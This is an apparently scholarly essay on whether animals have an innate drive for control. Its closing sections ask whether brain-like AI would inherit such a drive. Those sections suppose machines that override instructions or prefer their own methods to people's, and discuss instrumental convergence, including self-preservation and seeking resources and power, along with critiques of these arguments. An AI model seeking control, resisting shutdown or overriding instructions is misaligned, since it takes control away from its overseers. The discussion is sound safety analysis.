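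Mishima recounts that Wallace and colleagues (1973) moved these changes from the earned food to the free food. At first, when a pigeon pecked a lit key, it got grain, a click sounded, the feeder lit up and the other lights in the chamber went off. The pigeons could also take grain from a dish, which caused none of these changes, but they kept pecking. The experimenters then left the feeder light on permanently and made reaching into the dish, rather than pecking, cause the click and turn off the other lights. Pecking still produced grain, but the birds almost stopped doing it. They resumed when the experimenters restored the original arrangement. In another experiment, pigeons with two dishes of free grain preferred the one where reaching in changed the lights.

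If the pigeons had wanted to control their food, they should have kept pecking in the middle phase, when pecking still worked. But they may have wanted to control the lights. Turning off the lights by reaching into a dish clearly makes something happen, so White's effectance motivation would cover it. The experimenters would have needed a yoked control to tell whether the pigeons liked making the lights change or liked seeing them change.

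Conditioned reinforcers can also sustain a surprising amount of work. Alferink, Crossman and Cheney (1973) trained pigeons to make up to 300 pecks for each serving of grain. They then made grain available all the time, so completing a run of pecks only turned on the feeder light for three seconds. The birds pecked less than before but kept the same pattern. Their pecking fell much further when it no longer turned on the light. The birds often ate from the feeder when its light was off, so they did not need the light as a signal to eat.

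Sights and sounds are not the whole explanation. Neuringer's pigeons stopped pecking when pecks no longer produced grain, and Mishima cites three other groups who found that a change in sights or sounds was not enough to keep animals working.

### Training, bare cages and play

In many early experiments, a rat learned to press a lever and first saw the dish of free food on the day of the test. Rats are wary of unfamiliar things, so they may have kept pressing because they were afraid of the dish. Mitchell, Scott and Williams (1973) found that rats with equal and alternating experience of both sources preferred the free food. But when Carder and Beckman (1975) trained some rats with a full dish in the box and others with an empty one, the two groups later earned similar amounts of food. Mishima lists eleven studies in which animals worked despite equal experience of both sources. Fear of the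 dish therefore probably explains only part of the early results.

Habit is harder to dismiss. Mishima reports that 44% of Jensen's rats earned more than half their food by pressing, though only one of the six groups had more than 640 rewarded presses. Many rats with less practice therefore also preferred to press, so Taylor's remark that rats needed that much training must be about the group averages.

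Habit should weaken as an animal gets used to having a choice, and it did for rats in a T-shaped maze. Some had practised a short route to food 45 times and a route twice as long 90 times. They took the short route on only 20% of their first 15 choices, but preferred it after that. Rats with equal practice on both routes preferred the short one from the start. Taylor's rats, which lost interest in the bar over 15 days, also fit this pattern. But we can't tell from either experiment what would happen if the longer route or the bar gave the rat something interesting to do.

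Boredom might explain why caged animals work for free food, but the evidence is mixed. Coburn and Tarte's rats from bare cages worked more than rats from stimulating ones. In an earlier study by Tarte, Townsend and Vernon (1973), rats raised in standard cages, or in cages with running wheels, earned much of their food, while rats raised with toys and tunnels took mostly free food. But rats raised in cages half the standard size also took mostly free food, and they should have worked the most if boredom made rats work. Tarte and colleagues suspected that the results had more to do with how different the test box was from the rats' home cages.

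Play probably contributes a little. The grizzly bears handled empty boxes for about a fifth as long as boxes with apples in them, so interest in the boxes themselves could account for that share of the time. The kea were more interested in lids when there was nothing to eat.

In 1963 Jensen suggested a simpler explanation, that rats find pressing a lever intrinsically appealing. Alferink and colleagues objected that this only restates what the rats did.

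### Hunger, effort and compulsion

Most experiments have found that hungrier animals work less for food they could have free. Tarte and Snyder (1972) found the opposite in rats, which earned more of their food the longer they had gone without it, but Mishima judges that later evidence, on balance, contradicts this finding. The effect of hunger doesn't help much in choosing between explanations, because a hungry animal has good reason to put off sampling, playing and exercising control.

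Requiring more effort also reduces the behaviour. Carder and Berkowitz's rats preferred earned pellets to free ones when earning a pellet took one or two presses, but preferred free pellets when it took ten. The usual explanation is that animals dislike effort and will tolerate only a limited amount of it for whatever they get from working besides food.

But animals may not always try to avoid work. Pigeons peck at a key that lights up before food comes, even when they don't have to, and some keep pecking when each peck cancels the food. In *Aversive functions of response effort*, Pinkston and Libman (2017) question the evidence that animals respond less when more force is required. An ordinary lever records only presses that are hard enough to move it. Pinkston and Libman used a sensor that also detected lighter presses, and gave rats food for every five presses above a required force. As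 the required force rose, the rats pressed harder and made more presses in total, but fewer that counted toward food.

This shows that a drop in recorded presses is poor evidence that effort is unpleasant, though it doesn't show that rats enjoy pressing hard, because many of the extra presses were too weak to earn anything. Carder and Berkowitz's result is less open to this objection, because their rats switched to another source of the same food. But ten presses take longer than one, so their rats may have been avoiding the delay more than the effort.

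Some researchers treat unnecessary work as a symptom. *The influence of cost manipulation on water contrafreeloading* suggests that rats given repeated doses of quinpirole, a drug that activates certain dopamine receptors, may keep working for water because of something like a compulsion. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Higher levels of D2R and D3R in the frontal–striatal regions*, used contrafreeloading as a measure of compulsive behaviour in 17 male rats, nine of which had earlier received morphine. The rats could drink sugar water from a bottle or earn the same sugar water by poking their noses into a hole. The share they earned fell significantly when the number of pokes required rose from one to three.

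If the rats were working out of compulsion, raising the requirement from one poke to three should have put them off less than it did. However, the one-poke test always came first, so they may just have been losing interest. The morphine made no significant difference to how much they worked for sugar water they could have free. In a larger group of rats, it did increase work in a task where the number of pokes needed for each reward rose from 1 to 2, 4, 6, 9 and so on.

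The 17 rats also did the task with rising work requirements, in four later sessions. Rats that had earned a larger share of their sugar water in the three-poke test worked harder in the fourth session, but not significantly so in the first three. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated sessions bring out compulsive responding. With four independent tests, chance would produce at least one result this strong about 7% of the time. The experiment therefore gives little reason to regard a healthy animal that works for free food as compulsive.

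### What a drive for control would add

An animal that eats from a dish has as much control over its food as one that presses a lever, because it can eat whenever it wants. A drive for control therefore doesn't clearly predict contrafreeloading. It does predict that an animal will prefer food that its own response produces to the same food delivered at the same times regardless of what it does.

Several experiments have compared these two kinds of food. Mishima describes work with rats by Singh (1970) and Morgan (1974). Andrews and Zentall (2018), in *To peck or not peck*, summarise work with birds by Neuringer (in a separate 1969 experiment), Moore and Fantino (1975), and Brinker and Treadway (1975).

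| Experiment | Animals | Earned food came after | Unearned food came after | Preferred food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, first | rats | 1, 3 or 11 presses | the average time those presses took | earned |
| Singh, second | rats | the first press once a fixed time had passed | 30 seconds | earned |
| Morgan | rats | the first press once a fixed or variable time had passed | a fixed or variable time | unearned |
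| Neuringer | pigeons | the first peck once a fixed time had passed | the same time | neither |
| Moore and Fantino | pigeons | the first peck once a variable time had passed | a similar time | neither |
| Brinker and Treadway | four quail | the first peck once a variable time had passed | a variable time | earned in one bird, neither consistently in three |

Singh's rats are the best evidence in this table for a drive for control. As predicted, they preferred earned food even when each pellet took 11 presses, and their preference was no weaker than with one press. In Singh's first experiment, a rat that pressed faster could get earned food sooner than unearned food, but in the second it could not speed up the timer. Singh also found that children aged five and six got 63% of their marbles by pressing a lever, when they could have got them by sitting on a chair. The chair is a weak comparison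 because sitting on it is also something a child does to get marbles, and it is duller than pressing a lever.

But Morgan used similar equipment, and his rats preferred the free food. Both experiments put the rats in two connected boxes and measured where they got their food. Mishima points out that this measure does not separate choosing a source from feeding at it. A rat may stay at a lever because it is in the middle of pressing. It would help to know whether Singh's lever clicked, because the earned food might then have come with a sound that the free food lacked.

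Moore and Fantino used concurrent chains, which keep choosing separate from feeding. Their pigeons pecked less when pecking was unnecessary, but still at a moderate rate. Andrews and Zentall regard this as a weakness, because two situations with similar amounts of pecking are a poor test of whether birds avoid effort. For a test of control, the similarity is an advantage, because a liking for control should have been easier to see when a dislike of pecking was less likely to cancel it out. The birds had a second reason to prefer earned food, since they could tell from a peck when it might arrive, but they showed no preference.

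An inability to tell earned food from free food probably doesn't explain the pigeons' lack of preference. Experimenters have trained pigeons to peck one of two keys to report whether an event depended on their own response. Neuringer's result is less useful because he darkened the chamber while the pigeons waited for free food, and they may have disliked the dark.

Andrews and Zentall matched the waiting times more closely than these experiments did, but asked a slightly different question. In one situation, a pigeon got grain if it did not peck a lit key for ten seconds, and each peck restarted the clock. In the other, the bird had to wait as long as it had on the previous trial and then peck. After one trial of each, it could choose between them. In the last phase, six of the twelve pigeons chose the situation without pecking at least 80% of the time. Five had little or no preference, and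 one somewhat preferred pecking, choosing it 63.5% of the time.

Both situations gave the birds control, because a bird that gets food for not pecking the key can delay the food by pecking it. The experiment therefore tested whether pigeons like pecking, and most of them either didn't like it or didn't care. This result is less clear than it looks, because birds that weren't pecking the key weren't always resting. Some paced about, pecked the floor, or pecked the key too gently to restart the wait for food. A bird's behavior while it waited had little to do with which situation it preferred.

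Pigeons have also seemed to prefer food they couldn't influence. *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* reports an experiment in which pecking a red key cancelled the coming food, while pecking a white key made no difference. The experimenters made food follow the white key as often as the birds had obtained it with the red one. When both keys lit up together, all eight pigeons preferred white. But the birds showed this preference by pecking, and they had learned that pecking red cancelled food. They may have avoided pecking the red key without disliking the arrangement in which their pecks could cancel food.

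Most contrafreeloading can therefore be explained without a drive for control, and the more direct tests, apart from Singh's experiments, found little evidence of one. But these tests used few animals and could easily have missed a slight preference. A better test would repeat Singh's comparison with well-fed rats and concurrent chains, give both kinds of food the same click and light, and yoke the unearned food to each rat's own earlier sessions.

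## Is there one drive for control, inherited across species?

The best case for a single inborn drive draws on many kinds of evidence, so no one experiment has to settle the matter. Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010), in *Born to Choose*, make the case in five steps:

1. Animals and people cope better with stress when they feel in control, so natural selection could have favoured a desire for control.
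2. Animals and people prefer an option that leads to a further choice, even when the choice brings no extra reward.
3. Losing choice or control distresses them.
4. Four-month-old infants already react this way, before they can have learned that their society values independence.
5. Control engages a network linking the prefrontal cortex with the striatum, regions that also deal with reward and emotion.

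They conclude that the desire for control is innate, and they compare it to hunger. If they are right, one motive could explain findings as different as a pigeon's preference for having two keys to choose from and the harm that uncontrollable shock does to a rat. It might also explain contrafreeloading, which they don't discuss.

### Culture and experience

Leotti and colleagues argue mainly against the idea that people want control because their society has taught them to value it. Evidence from rats and infants counts against that idea, but it doesn't rule out learning, because a laboratory rat has learned a great deal from its own life. *Born to Choose* itself describes how an animal could learn to like choice. According to the caption of its first diagram, when a chosen action brings a reward, the reward reinforces the opportunity to choose as well as the action. That would make choice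 a conditioned reinforcer.

To support the claim that animals prefer choice, they cite Catania and Sagvolden's experiment with four pigeons and Suzuki's with macaques, but not *Escape from freedom*, in which pigeons avoided a choice. They also write that making a second choice takes more energy, which would make the preference more impressive. But Catania and Sagvolden's pigeons had to peck for their food in either situation, so free choice may not have required any extra effort.

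Some of the evidence about distress comes from experiments on physical restraint, which gives rodents ulcers and raises their stress hormones without directly injuring them. A restrained rat has lost control, but it also can't run or hide, and a small prey animal may react to being held as if a predator had caught it. Leotti and colleagues add that species with large home ranges in the wild pace more in captivity, and lose more of their young, than species with small ones. They suggest the harm depends on how many choices captivity takes away. But a home range measures how far an animal travels, not how many choices it makes, and these animals may miss travelling.

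The infants first learned that their own behaviour produced a reward. They became upset when experimenters kept delivering rewards regardless of what the infants did. This is good evidence that very young children notice a loss of control. But the rewards had also become harder to predict, and a response that used to work had stopped working. By four months, infants have also had plenty of practice at getting fed by crying. A useful comparison would be with infants who received the same rewards but had never controlled them.

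The brain evidence is also ambiguous. Rewards that people earn activate the striatum more than rewards they simply receive. Leotti and colleagues suggest that choice may therefore be rewarding in itself, but they also report that the striatum responds to stronger incentives and to striking stimuli. An animal that learns which of its actions bring rewards must treat earned rewards differently from others, whether or not it enjoys earning them.

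Leotti and colleagues list as a question for future research whether exercising choice is rewarding independently of its consequences. The desire for choice can be innate, rather than learned, only if it is rewarding in this way.

### Inherited, evolved twice or learned afresh

A desire for control could be innate in both pigeons and people even if they didn't inherit it from a common ancestor. Octopuses and people both have camera-like eyes, for example, but the eyes evolved separately. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) defines homology as two species sharing a trait because both inherited it, without interruption, from a common ancestor. It defines convergent evolution as similar pressures producing similar traits in two lines whose common ancestor had neither. A behaviour can also appear in different species because each animal learns it for itself.

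For pigeons and people, the relevant ancestor is a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* sets out three conditions for concluding that an ability arose among the early members of a group:

- Varied species from the group's early branches have the ability, and it depends on homologous brain mechanisms that develop in the same way.
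- Relatives outside the group lack the ability or produce it with different mechanisms, or else the simplest account is that the group's early members put an older mechanism to new use.
- The ability would have been useful to the group's early members.

The evidence on free choice easily meets the last condition, because spare options are useful to almost any animal, but it doesn't meet the others. The experiments were on birds (pigeons and hens) and mammals (rats, monkeys and apes). Lizards, turtles and crocodiles descend from the same ancestor as these animals, but researchers don't seem to have tested whether they prefer free choice.

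Results from those reptiles would matter because biologists generally prefer the evolutionary history with the fewest changes, a principle called parsimony. *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use* describes how researchers use this principle to ask whether the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees used tools. If lizards, turtles and crocodiles all preferred free choice, the simplest history would be a single origin in the common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles. If none did, a single origin would require four changes, one gain and three separate losses, while two origins, one in birds and one in mammals, would require only two.

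Explaining the preference by learning requires no new evolutionary change, because birds and mammals already share the ability to learn from rewards. Learning is therefore a simpler explanation than either kind of evolved preference, unless someone finds the preference in animals that have had no chance to learn it.

Van Zeeland and colleagues cite reports of contrafreeloading in giraffes, cattle, maned wolves, mink and even Siamese fighting fish. A very old inherited drive would explain why so many species do this, but so would any habit that animals easily pick up while looking for food.

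### Half of the network is old

Leotti and colleagues expect the brain basis of control to lie in evolutionarily old regions. The striatum is one such region. It belongs to the basal ganglia, whose basic wiring is virtually identical in mammals and lampreys, according to *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, although their lineages separated about 500 million years ago. *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex* treats the striatum in birds and mammals as homologous.

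The prefrontal cortex doesn't fit the idea of one drive inherited across species. Birds have a region with similar functions, the nidopallium caudolaterale, which helps them hold information in mind and apply abstract rules. Like the prefrontal cortex, it receives a dense supply of dopamine. But it belongs to a part of the forebrain with no direct counterpart in mammals, and Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that the two regions "cannot be homologous".

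The evidence on how bird and mammal brains evolved is more mixed. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes research that tracked developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The adult circuits looked much alike, but they had formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions. Birds and mammals inherited some components of these circuits, including inhibitory neurons, which quiet other cells. Specialists still disagree about how much of the resemblance comes from the common ancestor.

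If the proposed drive depends on the prefrontal circuit that detects control in rats, pigeons can't have inherited the same circuit, and their liking for a second key needs another explanation. If the drive depends on the striatum, it could be extremely old. But the striatum is also central to ordinary reward learning, so we would expect pigeons and people to share that structure even if both had only learned to like having options.

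### Paying for news

Finding a species that lacks a preference can be more informative than finding another that has it. If the species learns well from rewards but still lacks the preference, ordinary learning may not be enough to produce it. Researchers have tried this argument with a different preference, for advance information about food.

In the usual experiment, an animal picks one of two options, waits several seconds, and then gets either food or nothing. One option immediately produces a signal showing which it will be, while the other produces signals that reveal nothing. The animal can't use this information to change the outcome, so it gains predictability without control. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) tested starlings in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Ojeda, Murphy and Kacelnik tested rats in *Paradoxical choice in rats*, and Ajuwon, Monteiro and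 colleagues (2025) tested eight goldfish in *Do goldfish like to be informed?*

| Animals | Chance of food with news | Chance of food without news | What they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlings | 20% | 50% | news, 99.9% of the time |
| Starlings | 10% | 50% | news, about as often |
| Starlings | 5% | 50% | news about 75% of the time, not significantly above chance |
| Rats | 40% | 50% | mostly news |
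| Rats | 20% | 50% | mostly the option with more food |
| Goldfish | 50% | 50% | no preference |

(Ajuwon and colleagues cite the starlings' preference at 5% as significant, but it was not significant in the original results because the birds varied too much.) Pigeons have given up even more food for news. Anselme and Blaisdell, in *Differences in Paradoxical Choice Between Pigeons (Columba livia) and Rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, cite an experiment in which pigeons still preferred the news when the other option could have given them 35 times as much food.

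Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the starlings' choices by a rule that works well in the wild, where a bird can abandon a chase once it knows that the prey will escape. Suppose that each wait lasts ten seconds, and that a bird can leave as soon as it sees bad news. With a 20% chance of food, it waits only two seconds per choice on average:

with news: 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.10 rewards per second of waiting

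without news: 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 rewards per second of waiting

The food rate with news stays at 0.10 however small the chance of food, because the average wait shrinks in proportion. This fits the starlings' persistence when the chance was 10%. The calculation leaves out the time between choices, as the model assumes the birds do. In the laboratory the birds had to sit out the whole wait, so they got less food by following the same rule. The original model doesn't explain why rats gave up the news when choosing it meant getting less food.

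Anselme and Blaisdell suspect that birds appear to value information more than rats do partly because of the equipment. Many of the rat experiments used two similar levers as the signals for food and no food. When a lever signaled food and darkness signaled no food, rats did prefer the informative option. Pigeons can also behave like rats. In one experiment, most of them preferred the option with more food when they had to press treadles and the signals were changes in the room lighting. The same birds switched to the informative option when lit keys replaced both the treadles and the room lights. If a change of equipment can reverse the preference of individual birds, a difference between species tested with different equipment is weak evidence about what they inherited.

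The goldfish had over 500 choices each and never came to prefer advance news of whether food was coming. They had learned what the signals meant, since they stayed near the feeder when food was coming and swam away when it wasn't. Ajuwon and colleagues reason that if ordinary conditioning were enough to make animals want news, goldfish should want it too. They cautiously suggest that some birds and mammals have evolved a separate interest in reducing uncertainty.

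However, the fish's other choices weaken this argument. When the fish could choose directly between signals, they picked certain food over a 50% chance only 46% of the time, but they strongly avoided the signal for no food. Suppose they valued the first two signals at 1 and the signal for no food at 0.2. The option with news would then be worth 0.6 on average, and the option without news would be worth 1. If conditioning drove their choices, these fish should therefore avoid the news, or at best be indifferent to it. They were in fact slower to approach the option with news when it was the only one available.

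Research on advance information is much further along than research on control, with larger effects and more direct comparisons between species, but researchers still haven't settled on one mechanism. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) review the field in *To know or not to know?* and conclude that curiosity, conditioned reinforcement and foraging rules could all contribute to the preference for advance information. They add that virtually nothing is known about how this preference develops as an animal grows up.

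Pigeons also have a much stronger preference for news than for choice. They have turned down 35 times as much food to get news that gives them no control, whereas a second working key shifts their pecking roughly as much as a difference of about 10% in food would. The procedures differ too much for an exact comparison, but we would not expect such a gap if both preferences came from a general desire to master the environment.

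### Do the same animals do all three?

If a single drive for control exists, a rat that strongly prefers free choice should also care more than most rats about ending a shock itself, and should work more for food it could have free. No published experiment seems to have measured all three in the same animals.

Such an experiment would need more animals than researchers normally use. Scores for weak preferences are noisy, and noise hides correlations. Suppose that animals' free-choice scores correlate at 0.4 from one test to the next, and their contrafreeloading scores at 0.6. Even if one drive fully determined both behaviours, the expected correlation between them would be only:

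√(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49

An experiment needs about 30 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Most free-choice experiments have used fewer than a dozen. Researchers would also need to measure something unrelated to control, such as how fast each animal learns to tell two colours apart. Otherwise, a correlation might mean only that some animals are more active or learn faster.

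Smith and colleagues gave the same eight kea both the lid task and the walnut task, which provides a small test of whether even contrafreeloading is one trait. Seven birds worked significantly more often with lids than with nutshells. The two that chose the lid most often, Blofeld and Bruce, never chose a nut in its shell. Harley Quinn chose nuts in their shells most often, five times out of 20, but was among the three birds that chose the lid least.

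The correlation between the two tasks, calculated from the individual results of all eight kea, is −0.40. A shared drive should produce a positive correlation, but eight birds are far too few to establish a correlation of this size. The lid scores also ranged only from 14 to 18 out of 36, and eight sets of 36 coin tosses would usually vary more. The birds may not have differed at all in their liking for lids, in which case the correlation can't show whether the two tasks reflect a shared drive.

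Results from chickens are more positive. In *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens*, birds that went outdoors more also spent more time in a chamber where they had earlier foraged through loose material. The material had been removed before the test, so they weren't just enjoying the feel of it. They showed the same preference in three test periods, each with a different material. This suggests a stable difference between individuals that affects more than one behaviour. But both behaviours involve searching and exploring, which birds could do without any interest in control.

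### Several mechanisms with similar results

The rival view is that separate mechanisms produce behaviour that looks like a desire for control. A pigeon may prefer two keys to one because having a choice has usually led to reward, a rat may press a lever because it wants the shock to stop, and a starling may dig in sand because it likes finding hidden food.

Even the preference for free choice may have several causes other than valuing control. *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, a study of people, gives two reasons, besides differences in attention, why they might favour options they chose themselves over options a computer picked. The computer's pick may not be what they wanted, which is unpleasant. Or they may talk themselves into liking what they chose, to stop thinking about the good points of what they turned down.

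The last reason could apply to animals too. Leotti and colleagues report that monkeys and preschool children also change their preferences after choosing. So do people with amnesia who can't remember choosing, so the change doesn't seem to depend on deliberate self-justification. Leotti and colleagues count this as evidence for an inborn need for control. But liking an object more after choosing it is different from wanting to be the one who chooses.

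A single drive for control is not clearly simpler than a collection of mechanisms, because most of those mechanisms have to exist anyway. Animals learn from rewards, avoid pain and look for food whether or not they also want control. We would also have to explain why the drive didn't appear in some cases where it should have, such as in the rats that made no effort to stay with shocks they could end.

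The view that these behaviours have separate mechanisms also has a weakness, because its supporters can invent another mechanism for each awkward result. To be testable, it has to predict that one behaviour can change without the others. Researchers could silence the medial prefrontal cortex in rats, which removes the protection that control gives against later stress, and then measure free choice and contrafreeloading. Both should weaken if one drive depends on that circuit, but if the mechanisms are separate, the rats might well go on choosing and working as before.

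Another test would be whether having control reduces the desire for it, as eating reduces hunger. If so, a rat that has spent the day controlling its own lights and heating should have a weaker preference for free choice than a yoked partner that had the same light and heat without controlling them. Ono's pigeons did come to prefer free choice after going without it, but they also came to prefer forced choice after going without that.

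## Would a machine copied from mammalian brain circuits want control?

The answer depends on which parts of the brain engineers copy and on where the animals' preference for control comes from. Engineers could emulate one animal's whole brain, including what it had learned. They could copy only the learning machinery of the cortex and striatum, without anything an animal had learned. Or they could copy that machinery together with the innate drives, which depend largely on the hypothalamus and brainstem.

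### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, separates learning from innate drives in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026). It is part of a series on "brain-like AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that works on the same principles as a brain. His "learning subsystem" makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with random settings and produces nothing useful at first, perhaps only twitches. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains instincts specified by the genome and sends the reward signals that train the learning subsystem. Much the same learning method can produce a person who seeks status or a squirrel that buries nuts, depending on what the steering subsystem rewards.

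This division resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which newer layers sit on top of a reptile's brain. But Byrnes avoids that theory's main evolutionary mistake because he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems.

In his account, the steering subsystem has no direct access to what an animal has learned. The genome can make a mouse run from a dark shape expanding overhead because a brainstem circuit can detect such a shape, but it can't attach a reaction to the idea of debt this way, because nothing fixes in advance which cells in the cortex will represent debt.

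The idea of an innate drive for control faces a difficulty. A sweet taste reaches the brainstem directly, but an animal has to infer controllability from how its actions relate to what happens later. The steering subsystem would need some way to receive that information. In rats, the prefrontal circuit that detects control over a shock might provide it, but nobody has shown that this circuit makes them seek control.

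Byrnes doesn't mention a drive for control among his examples of innate drives. He sorts the drives a machine might have into three groups: those it needs to become intelligent, possibly including curiosity; other human drives, such as hunger, fear of spiders and the social instincts; and drives that engineers invent, such as one to increase a bank balance. He expects developers to include the drives that intelligence requires, ignore the other human ones and add some of their own.

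If Byrnes is right, a mammalian drive for control would probably get into a machine only if it helped the machine learn. It might well do so, since an infant that enjoys making things happen will find out what its hands can do. He thinks a machine needs built-in curiosity only early in training. Later it may seek information because it has learned that information is useful, and it could come to seek control for the same reason.

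### What each kind of copy would inherit

| What engineers copy | If the preference is an innate drive | If it is a by-product of reward learning | If it is a habit learned in one life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole adult brain | The machine has it | The machine has it | The machine has it if that animal did |
| Learning machinery with new rewards | The machine lacks it unless engineers add it | The machine has it if the copy is detailed enough | The machine lacks it at first but may learn it |
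| Learning machinery and innate drives | The machine has it | The machine has it if the copy is detailed enough | The machine lacks it at first but may learn it |

The by-product is the easiest to copy by accident. People seem to learn more from successes that follow their own choices, and so overrate what they chose. Suppose that engineers copied this bias into a machine whose only reward is for better solar cells. When the machine picks a method itself, it has a learning rate of 0.2 for successes and 0.1 for failures, but when a person picks, the two rates are equal. A method that works 60% of the time will settle at a value V where:

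0.6 × 0.2 × (1 − V) = 0.4 × 0.1 × V, so V = 0.75

The machine would then prefer its own method to a person's method that works 70% of the time, even though nobody gave it a drive for control. This fits Byrnes's claim that all motivation ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, because without a reward, the bias would have nothing to exaggerate.

However, a rough copy could easily leave out the bias. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes argues that building brain-like AGI requires far less knowledge than understanding the whole brain. He expects the result to resemble actor-critic reinforcement learning, an existing method in which one part of a program picks actions and another predicts how much reward will follow. Engineers who copied the brain at that level would have no reason to reproduce a quirk of its dopamine signals.

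If wanting control is a learned habit, whether the machine has it depends on its own training. Rewards changed how much students and preschool children liked choosing, and could do the same to a machine. A machine that often earned rewards by overriding instructions could come to prefer deciding for itself, while one that did better by following instructions could come to prefer being told what to do.

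Copying the innate drives as well has some appeal for safety, because they include the social instincts behind kindness and guilt. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Byrnes contrasts this "social-instinct AGI" with "controlled AGI", whose drives engineers choose so that it does what they intend. But his list of social instincts also includes status and jealousy. If mammals have an innate drive for control, engineers who copied the whole hypothalamus and brainstem would copy that too. To leave it out, they would have to know which circuit produces it.

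### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating one. Both reproduce the brain's outputs, but only an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could write like that person, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention. Similarly, a simulation trained on records of a pigeon's pecking could reproduce the pigeon's preference for free choice without containing whatever causes that preference.

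By late 2026, nobody had emulated a mammal's brain. The largest complete wiring map, or connectome, came from a male fruit fly and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey is a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons, or roughly 0.2% of the brain.

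In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that it would cost $7–21 billion to check a map of a mouse brain by hand, as Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer*. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so that is $100 to $300 per neuron. At the lower price, checking the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. But the price is falling quickly, because newer AI methods make far fewer errors for people to correct.

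*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides emulation into scanning and "functionalization", which means turning the scan into a working model. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome, or wiring map, shows how many connections run between two neurons but not exactly how strong they are or how quickly they act. A copy made from the connectome alone might therefore lose an animal's learned habits, which probably depend on those strengths. Mineault adds that wiring accounts for more of what the brain does in flies than in the mammalian cortex, where learning matters more. Success with flies may therefore not carry over to mice.

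In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls it "still very much a work-in-progress". Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model can't learn, because its connections can't change. The pigeons' test wouldn't work on it, since the test depends on learning which key leads to a free choice.

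Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers trained a network based on a worm's connectome to move a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter reports in *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a model works like the brain it is based on. Mineault says "we have not uploaded flies", and found that most of the popular demonstrations he could check lacked a full loop from the senses to movement.

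Some projects are much larger but less like emulation. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. It represents the cortex at rest, so we can't learn anything about preferences from it. A Stanford initiative announced in November 2026 plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Copying the learning machinery alone may happen sooner. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is between 5 and 25 years away, though he admits it could come earlier or later.

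### Wanting control as a means

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins thinks a copied cortex would be safe because it would have no goals. In Byrnes's paraphrase, it would be like a map sitting on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone, and that a useful machine needs something to steer it. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* treats the design of the machine's reward function, the rule that decides what earns reward, as the critical problem.

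Almost any reward could give a capable machine a reason to seek control. If it wants better solar cells, it can make more progress with a bigger laboratory, and none if someone switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea, now known as instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same aims, because those aims help with so many goals. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), his list consists of self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers added keeping one's options open.

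A machine that seeks control for this reason doesn't need to like control, and it should hand control over whenever somebody else would serve its goal better. An agent that likes control would give up some reward to keep it, as people did in Munuera's experiment in order to choose for themselves.

The formal versions of the argument rely on counting goals. Suppose a machine can go left to a single outcome, or go right and then choose any of nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, its favourite is on the right nine times out of ten, so it should usually go right. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems in 2021. They started with any assignment of rewards to outcomes and considered every way of shuffling those rewards. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, at least as many shuffles favour the side with more options as favour the side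 with fewer.

But developers don't pick goals at random. If they successfully train the machine to want the outcome on the left, it will go left every time, however many options lie to the right. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher Gallow argues that even random goals would only bias a machine toward certain choices, not guarantee them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines both an informal argument from misaligned goals and the theorems, mainly Turner's, and concludes that neither establishes instrumental convergence in the strong form needed to show that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The example with ten outcomes is far from showing such a risk. A machine that keeps nine options open hasn't taken anything from anyone, and the calculation doesn't show how much it would sacrifice to keep them.

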